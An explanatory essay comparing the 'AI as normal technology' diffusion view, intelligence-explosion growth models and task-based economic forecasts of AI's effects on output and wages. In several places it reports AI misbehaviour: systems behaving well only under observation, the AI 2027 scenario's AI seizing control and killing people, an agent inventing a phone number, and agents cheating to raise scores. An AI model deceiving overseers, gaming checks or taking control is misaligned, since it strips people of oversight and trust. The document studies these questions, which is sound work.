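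Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, turn this caution into rules. But the example is also some evidence against the theory. Hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how badly it worked, so caution does not always keep a faulty product out of a dangerous setting.

Adaptation takes longest because nobody can do it alone. A company has to redesign jobs and procedures, as factory owners did after they bought electric motors, and sometimes a legislature has to change the law. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide also finds that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while a regulation or some other outside constraint still limits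 the overall pace. In law, faster work may just escalate the contest between the two sides. Legal change can also speed up adoption. Small drones spread rapidly in the United States after the aviation regulator published clear rules for them in 2016.

The prediction that change will take decades rests partly on these mechanisms and partly on precedent. Products improve as people use them, which leads more people to use them, and this loop took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan add that tasks lose value once machines do them cheaply, and people move on to other tasks, so they do not expect machines to take over a large part of the economy all at once. However, three precedents are a small sample, and the mechanisms show that there will be delays but not that the delays will add up to thirty years rather than eight.

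### Capability and power

Because slow economic change does not by itself rule out people losing control of very capable AI, Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A program capable of writing flawless court judgments has no power over anyone until a court starts to enforce them. Better tools and knowledge give humans today far more power than their distant ancestors had with almost the same brains.

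Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The danger is that greater capability will give an AI system more power and that people will then lose control of it. Those who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, or making it act as people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan think its power can be limited and would rather do that. An organisation can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, build in automatic shutdowns and make its actions reversible. They predict that more and more human work will consist of this kind of supervision.

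They also rely on organisations testing AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it considers stealing them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. But a system that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation would pass these early trials. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and argue that developers can detect it by examining the inside of a system and by using other AI. Their view of safety depends most on this claim, and the pace of adoption does not show whether it is true.

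Companies must also be willing to limit a system's power even when the system could make them money. "AI as Normal Technology" finds encouragement in self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for its caution, became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper is less encouraged by social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and companies that neglected safety still did well. Market pressure seems to work when customers and regulators can trace the damage to the product.

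### From slow change to resilience

According to the theory, AI does damage when somebody deploys it, so a government can act at that point and does not have to control research. Because nobody can predict most of the effects, Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They reject the usual alternative of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

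"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. It takes the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared resilience with risk analysis, precaution and legal liability. Many of its proposals would be useful under almost any theory of AI, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Others are riskier, such as releasing powerful models openly, which would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology but make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared. The paper recommends pursuing these riskier measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

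"AI as Normal Technology" treats reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. It recommends that governments fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to disclose more about AI use and failures, and count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits.

They most oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt that it can work, since the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think spam filters and secure browsers protect people from phishing better than restrictions on the model do, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user wants to sell a product or steal passwords. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products.

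Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, also argues for resilience, but starts from competition between nations. He argues that a country's gain from AI depends on how much benefit is left after the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. This is useful support for resilience because it does not depend on slow adoption.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the theory is not an argument against laws that address harms generative AI already causes or will soon cause, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Opponents of regulation may still be tempted to cite it as a reason to do nothing.

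### Can software spread faster than motors?

Factory owners often needed a new building to benefit fully from electric motors, while an office worker can start using AI just by opening a web page. People who think AI adoption is unusually fast often share a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that "deployment is not diffusion", because the early users were mostly curious and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. The important measure is how much people use a system and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

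The authors used to attribute the feeling of unprecedented speed to a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. People used to get new technology gradually, as prices fell, and learned about it along the way, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once and they must immediately decide whether to use it. The authors believe this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

Their own example suggests that the change could be more than slight. The reasoning models were unpopular partly because users had to select them from a menu. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically, although users had learned nothing new. One software update had removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year. Updates can therefore end delays caused by awkward products very quickly, but they cannot change licensing laws or merge departments.

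### Can agents do the adapting?

An AI agent might be able to study how a company works, write the missing software and integrate itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. If agents can do this, part of the adaptation would speed up as AI capabilities improve. In May 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan were extremely sceptical that agents could be "drop-in replacements" for workers without careful testing and integration.

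In April 2026, they and fifteen colleagues published an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, but everything around it was difficult, including the forms, a privacy policy on a public web page and Apple's review. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored the correct login details and invented a phone number for the review form. One of these errors required a human to step in. The process cost about $1,000, most of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost only $25.

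This is one run of one task, but it gives the objection some support. The agent dealt with an institution designed for people, without Apple having to change anything first. The invented phone number also shows that the reliability gap had not closed. Adaptation is still needed, and part of it now falls to Apple. The researchers warned the company a month before publication that it might soon receive thousands of such submissions.

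Alternatively, old companies may never adapt, and new ones may replace them. A firm built around agents from the start has no habits to change, just as a new factory had no line shafts to remove. The pace would then depend on how fast such firms could win customers, and they would still need licences, insurance and people's trust. Replacement would probably take years in medicine or banking but could be much quicker in advertising or software.

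### Slow does not mean familiar

Even if AI spreads slowly, its effects could be unlike those of earlier technologies. A country could take forty years to hand its important decisions to machines and still be unable to take them back. Electricity is a poor guide to that risk because electric motors never made decisions. The blogger oliviahelens warns in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI may be very different from "normal" technology, and considers work on governance and alignment urgent. A reader of the post's forum copy noted that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had made many of the same points earlier.

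Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept that the pace of change and its dangers are separate questions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The word "normal" makes this easy to miss, because it makes evidence of slow adoption sound like evidence of safety.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Thompson agrees with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

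Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a technology, so their case against restrictions rests on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws were already far better than unaided humans, that anyone could download them, and that defenders benefited. They add that the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

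But the theory's own claim that adoption is slow raises a difficulty for this answer. "AI as Normal Technology" wants schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to strengthen their defences, and these are some of the slowest organisations to adopt anything. If a criminal can use a new capability within days and a hospital needs five years to adopt a defence, slow diffusion makes the danger worse. The essay partly acknowledges this, noting that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government has a poor record of getting them to do so. Restrictions on access might therefore be most valuable for giving these organisations time to prepare, even if the restrictions only work for a few months.

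### What changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position on this last point. In 2025 they wrote that better automated detection of software flaws tends to favour defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless that changed. In May 2026 they wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that many poorly defended institutions would be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still want governments to put most of their effort into resilience.

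They also take agents' work on long tasks more seriously. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, they noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. They withdrew no predictions about the economy in these posts and repeated that rapid, widespread job losses were unlikely.

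### What would count against the theory

The account is easy to make unfalsifiable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it a worldview, says that many readers find it almost tautological, and describes it as a prescription as much as a prediction. Its proponents can therefore count slow adoption as a correct prediction and blame fast, harmful adoption on people ignoring their advice. However, several of their claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

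The most important test of Kapoor and Narayanan's view is the speed of adoption in consequential work. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in such tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they named the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure. If hospitals or banks handed important decisions to new models within a year or two of release, that would be strong evidence against them. So would large productivity gains at companies that adopted AI but changed nothing else, or sudden changes in many industries at once, since they expect each industry to move at its own pace. Their view of control would be hard to defend if careless companies regularly outcompeted careful ones in markets where customers could see the harm.

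They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought humans to the limit of forecasting ability. They replied that they meant trained teams with tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do. Testing the prediction requires specifying which tools the humans may use, because a team with simple software could lose to an AI system, while a team with the best available AI could copy its answer.

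In answer to a question from the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025. The prediction is loose, but a large fall in office employment by the end of 2027 would clearly contradict it.

They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, with each version designing a better one. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near this, and AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research. They argue that a system that improved its own design would still face outside limits, such as clinical trials that take years and the wait for regulatory approval.

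## Change driven by AI that speeds up AI research

Supporters of the acceleration account think AI differs from earlier technologies because AI systems can learn to do AI research. A better electric motor, for example, did little to help engineers invent the next one. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement also makes them better at finding further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress faster and faster, until AI systems are far more capable than people.

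The argument looks strongest on the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, because most of them are short or absent inside an AI company. Its engineers know how to use new models and want to. Much of their work already exists as code and experiment logs. A failed experiment wastes computing time but rarely hurts anybody, and a company usually needs no licence for a tool that only its own staff use. People may therefore adopt AI faster in AI research than in any other work, and using it there improves AI itself. This loop does not slow down when other organisations, such as hospitals, take years to change their procedures.

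### How the loop works

AI systems improve when developers use more computing power or better software. Software includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools. More computing power requires chips and power stations, while better software mainly requires research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far software alone could advance AI if the stock of chips stopped growing. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

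The loop starts when a company has a system that can do every task in AI research, from choosing a question to running the experiment. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could probably use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies search for software improvements that make each copy better at research or reduce the computing power it needs. The same chips can then do more research, and the cycle repeats.

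The first such systems may be very inefficient. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But research can speed up before it is fully automated. When AI does 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the remaining 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much human effort.

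Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months with human researchers. A workforce enlarged by AI might shorten that to roughly a month or two. Progress after that is harder to predict, since the easiest discoveries will be gone.

### A model with a threshold

Forethought explains the answer with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, researchers know enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work needed for each doubling triples while the number of copies only doubles.

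Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies finish them in a month and a half, which is less than the two months the first doubling took. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half while the number of copies doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

Instead of papers, the general model uses a number called *r*, the returns to software research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each copy of the AI needs less computing power or because it is a better researcher. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. Progress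 accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Forethought works through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before if *r* = 0.7, and 37 percent less time if *r* = 3. The table shows how many days each doubling takes, with the threshold case for comparison.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
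| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 8 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 300 | 150 | 74 |

Even in the slow case, AI systems would improve roughly 30-fold in under a year. That is perhaps similar to the yearly progress of leading systems when Forethought made the comparison, but that progress also drew on new chips and higher spending. The slow case would also start from systems that could already do AI research by themselves. A government that froze the supply of chips at that point might still face a year of progress at the earlier speed.

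### Is the threshold behind us or ahead?

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, did this for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take about 18 percent less time than the last, and at 0.8 it would take about 19 percent more, so the range includes both an explosion and a slowdown. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

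Forethought raises these figures to account for improvements they exclude, such as better ways of using a model after training and entirely new capabilities. Each adjustment could double *r*, and the resulting best guess is between 1 and 4. But the adjustments are rough guesses, and without them the evidence for a value above 1 is fairly weak.

The measured values may also be too high. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, but over the same decade laboratories also bought far more computing power for experiments. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that computing power, which would stay the same in a software-only explosion while the number of researchers grew enormously.

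*r* cannot stay high forever, because physics limits what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the explosion would last two doublings or twenty.

### From faster research to a different society

The growth model covers only what happens inside the laboratory. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) go further, with a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year for the decisive steps, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

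In the scenario, OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research. A multiplier compares the company's progress in algorithms with what its staff would achieve without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, when AI takes over all coding. It is 50 that September, when a single copy of the newest model is better at AI research than any human.

Military effects come early, through hacking. Thousands of copies of a model can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers faster than defenders can repair them. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and both governments start to treat a lead of a few months as decisive. This belief makes sense because a few months of accelerated research produce years of ordinary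 progress. The summary of AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or the effective surrender of the weaker side.

In the scenario, economic change follows the speedup in AI research. In July 2027 OpenBrain sells a cheaper version of its model, and companies nearly stop hiring new programmers. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps racing to develop more capable AI, and in 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. Human workers take instructions from the AI through phones and glasses. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

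In *AI 2027*, the state changes because officials come to depend on the AI for advice. In the racing ending, the AI has developed its own goals, uses their trust to gain control, and kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds an AI that it can monitor. Humanity survives, but a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up with power over its future.

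In the scenario, rivalry leads governments to override slow institutions. This claim resembles Dafoe's argument that competition forces people to adopt new technologies. It is plausible for weapons and the factories that make them, where wartime governments have often suspended ordinary rules. It is less plausible for medicine. Even in the scenario, new drugs arrive every week in 2028, but their passage through the American drug regulator is described as "excruciatingly slow".

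How power shifts depends on which feedback loop drives most of the progress. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two loops besides the one in which AI improves AI software. AI could also design better chips, and AI and robots could build more chips and chip factories. An explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or even one company, because it wouldn't require outside help. An explosion that includes chip production would begin more gradually and spread power more widely, since it depends on suppliers in many countries and industries.

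### Progress that the public does not see

In the diffusion account, society changes when somebody deploys AI, so outsiders can watch it happen. When AI speeds up AI research, the decisive change may take place in a company's own data centres. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has good reason to keep its best models to itself, because they are dangerous in the wrong hands and more valuable as researchers than as products. The company had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only internally.

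Faster research also makes any delay matter more. If algorithms advance at ten times the normal pace, a model that reaches the public three months late is behind by as much progress as would normally take two and a half years.

According to the summary of AI 2027, the public was already months behind AI companies' internal models in 2025, and greater secrecy may widen the gap. A small group of company leaders and officials would then make the most important decisions with little oversight.

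A law that applies when a product goes on sale would not cover most of this change. Neither would a law that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because better software lets a company reach the same capability with less. Forethought suggests that companies measure their software progress, disclose it to trusted outsiders, and test new models for the ability to automate AI research. Companies could also promise not to exceed a certain pace of progress, such as five times the recent pace, until they have strong security and outside oversight.

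### What automated researchers could do in 2026

AI companies already use AI for much of their programming, but nobody knows how much faster it makes them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI 2027 forecasters, collects conflicting estimates. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put the speed-up at about 4 times on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, though employees of an AI company may well overestimate the help they get. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this figure is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

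The disagreement greatly changes forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, starts from a speed-up of 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects coding to be fully automated when the speed-up reaches about 20. That would take about 21 months. With his other numbers unchanged, it would take 13 months starting from the survey's figure and nearly four years starting from METR's lowest figure.

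More elaborate models have not settled the timing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same forecasters, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected smaller speed-ups before then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33, one of which can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

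Better evidence exists on whether AI can do a piece of research from start to finish. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and looked for changes that improved scores on several safety tests at once without making the model less capable. They succeeded on all ten faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, against 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they had refined their method through repeated testing,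 while the human result was for the average idea.

An earlier experiment shows that such work can be cheap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents worked in parallel on how to train a model without correct answers to learn from. After 800 hours of combined work, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap, where 100 percent would mean matching a model trained on correct answers. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

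Both experiments gave the agents a score to raise. Judging which research is worth doing is a separate skill, and there is less evidence on it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement. P-Zero used tasks whose answers researchers can verify, so the result may not apply to choices that nobody can check.

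A score can also mislead. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which agents produced hundreds of code changes full of jargon, and the researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. Sometimes the agents cheated openly to raise the score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes from problems like these that if a company combines a large body of automated research into one estimate of how safe its next model is, that estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

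This evidence supports part of the loop. Capabilities research has many convenient measures, such as how well a model writes code or how much computing power it needs, but there is no comparable measure of whether a new kind of system is safe. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities research sooner than safety research, which is roughly what goes wrong at OpenBrain.

### Chips, experiments and factories

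Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and adding researchers does not add computing power. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but this limit means its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Its overall progress speeds up by less than that, because about half of normal progress comes from adding chips rather than from better algorithms.

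Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. But if the value of some ideas is apparent only at full scale, the researchers will have to wait for time on the largest machines, however capable they are.

Training time raises a similar difficulty, since a new model may take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. On this view, retraining would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. The *AI 2027* forecasting model left out retraining time until 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

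Other critics point to physical limits, since a factory still has to be built after AI has improved its design. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates this objection from the one about computing power. Factories and regulation limit how fast AI can automate the economy, but they do not stop AI from improving inside a data centre. The distinction is sound, and it narrows what the growth model can prove. Even if *r* were very high, we could not infer from it how soon a robot could replace a plumber, or how much the slowest steps would hold back total output, which economists study with separate models.

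The physical limits also slow some uses of AI more than others. New drugs need trials and new power stations take time to build, but a cyberattack or a persuasive AI adviser to a president faces neither delay. If research does accelerate, some of the dangers could reach society well before most of the economic benefits.

### Observations that would test the account

A clear sign of the loop would be software efficiency doubling every one or two months, instead of about every six, at a company whose staff and computing power were growing no faster than before. Faster coding alone would be weak evidence, since OpenBrain's huge workforce of programmers achieved only a fourfold gain. The doubling time would also have to keep falling, because the model predicts a single jump followed by a slowdown when *r* is below 1.

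The account would be seriously undermined if companies automated nearly all of their research and the overall pace hardly changed. If a careful estimate of *r* for language models counted computing power as well as people and was still well below 1, it would be strong evidence against an explosion in software alone, but it would not rule out a slower explosion that included chips.

Predictions about society need to be tested separately from predictions about AI research. Suppose AI systems became far better than people at AI research, but five years later armies, ministries and most companies still worked much as they had before. The growth model would have correctly predicted progress in laboratories, but Kapoor and Narayanan would have been right about the rest of society. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI research under central control by mid-2026.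 Its authors think this has not happened, even though they judge that progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

Outsiders cannot currently make most of these observations. The companies know how fast their software improves and how much of the work AI does, but they publish little of this information in a form that others can check.

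## Economic models of automated tasks, output and wages

Economists use task-based models to estimate how much more a country will produce as AI improves, and whether its workers will earn more or less. The models express AI capabilities as numbers, which makes it easier to find the assumption people disagree about. Their results differ widely. Some economists expect AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, while others think it could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year.

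### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of these models build on work that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo began publishing in 2018. The models treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that the employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. An insurance clerk, for example, reads claims, checks them against the policy, telephones customers and settles disputes. Automation may take over the reading and leave the clerk with the other tasks.

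This affects wages in three ways. The insurer pays for software instead of clerks' time, which lowers demand for clerks (the displacement effect). But claims also become cheaper to handle, so the insurer can cut prices, which leaves customers with more money to spend and raises demand for tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear, such as checking the claims the software refused. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were created only half as fast as tasks were automated over the next thirty years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use these estimates in a model they built for the Anthropic Institute.

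The average wage always equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income, so a country can become much richer without its average wage rising. For example, if output per worker rose by a third while labour's share fell from 60 to 45 percent, the average wage would not change.

Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation, and the usual example is the self-checkout till. Customers do the cashier's work, and the shop saves too little to hire anyone else or cut its prices much. Agglomerations' *AI*, an essay against steering the technology, uses the mechanical telephone switch as a larger example. Operators who lost their jobs to it were less likely to be working years later, and those who found work tended to earn less. Younger women who entered the labour market afterwards found jobs elsewhere,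 without a significant fall in wages. A model with one average wage would not show the difference between these two groups.

Workers' gains also depend on how easily companies can get more capital, such as machines. Korinek and colleagues consider a case where AI raises productivity by about 3 percent by 2030. If capital were available without limit at its usual cost, competition would pass the whole gain to workers, and wages would be about 5.5 percent higher than without AI. This figure exceeds 3 percent because labour receives only 60 percent of income, so the same gain is larger relative to wages. But if capital becomes more expensive as demand for it grows, its owners keep much of the gain. Under the paper's main assumption about capital, wages would be only 1.9 percent higher.

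### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known forecast from the task model is in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. He relied on Hulten's theorem, a standard result for small changes. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. If reviewing contracts made up 1 percent of spending and became 20 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.2 percent.

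Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers. One study suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks. Another found that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed work, so he assumed that companies would use AI for 4.6 percent of all tasks within the decade. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 percent on average, and labour made up about 53.5 percent of the relevant costs. The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or a productivity gain of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and later gains would have to come from harder ones.

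The 23 percent figure is the weakest of these inputs because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built around its own cameras and products. An office can use a language model with much less adjustment.

Korinek and colleagues use the same multiplication with newer inputs. The table starts from Acemoglu's result and replaces his numbers one at a time with the 2030 values from their middle scenario, "substantial change".

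| Input | Acemoglu | Middle scenario, 2030 | Productivity gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Saving on each task | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 60% | 0.7% |
| All four changed | | | 3.2% |

The new savings figure is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.45 means costs fall by about 36 percent. Acemoglu's 27 percent would be 0.31 on that scale, so the third row slightly exaggerates the difference. No single input explains why the new result is five times as large, because three of them rise by half or more and their increases multiply.

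More recent measurements do not contradict Acemoglu. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and does 10 percent of the work in them, with a saving of at least 0.30. Those figures give a productivity gain of about 0.25 percent so far. The larger forecasts assume that all three numbers will grow quickly. Acemoglu's result depends most on the assumption that AI stays close to what it could do in 2023. That assumption is hard to defend for the share of tasks AI can affect, since AI systems can now do far more, but easier to defend for the share of work that companies hand over, which depends on the slow reorganisation that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

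Other economists have reached different results with almost the same method. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu expected over a decade.

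*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones from the start. The objection seems fair, because the multiplication covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and has no term for new products or for scientific discoveries that AI makes possible. It works best as an estimate of what AI will contribute if AI remains an office tool.

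### Weak links

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when a task gets much cheaper. The effect on output then depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, just as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and a fifth wheel adds nothing. When σ is between zero and 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit output. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to raise output without limit.

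For two equally important tasks with an elasticity of one half, the formula is simple:

Output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

A and B are the amounts of each task that get done. Suppose A is writing software and B is installing it in hospitals. When both are 1, output is 1. If installation stays at 1, doubling software raises output to 1.33, and ten times as much software raises it to 1.82. Even with unlimited software, output could only double, because it would still be limited by the amount of installation.

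Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this to the whole economy. If *s* is the share of spending that goes to the tasks that become free, output rises at most by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford also consider AI taking over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would then rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of one half, and by less than 20 percent with their preferred value of 0.3.

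But the formula keeps the amount of all other work the same, so it leaves the displaced workers idle. If the programmers in the two-task example retrained as installers and B doubled, output would quadruple. The ceiling therefore depends on whether people can move to the tasks that still need them, as well as on what machines can do. A programmer can't become a nurse in a few months, so the formula's lower ceiling is more realistic in the first years than in the long run.

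The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it. Studies of labour and capital also suggest a low elasticity, although Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates of the elasticity between tasks are above 1.

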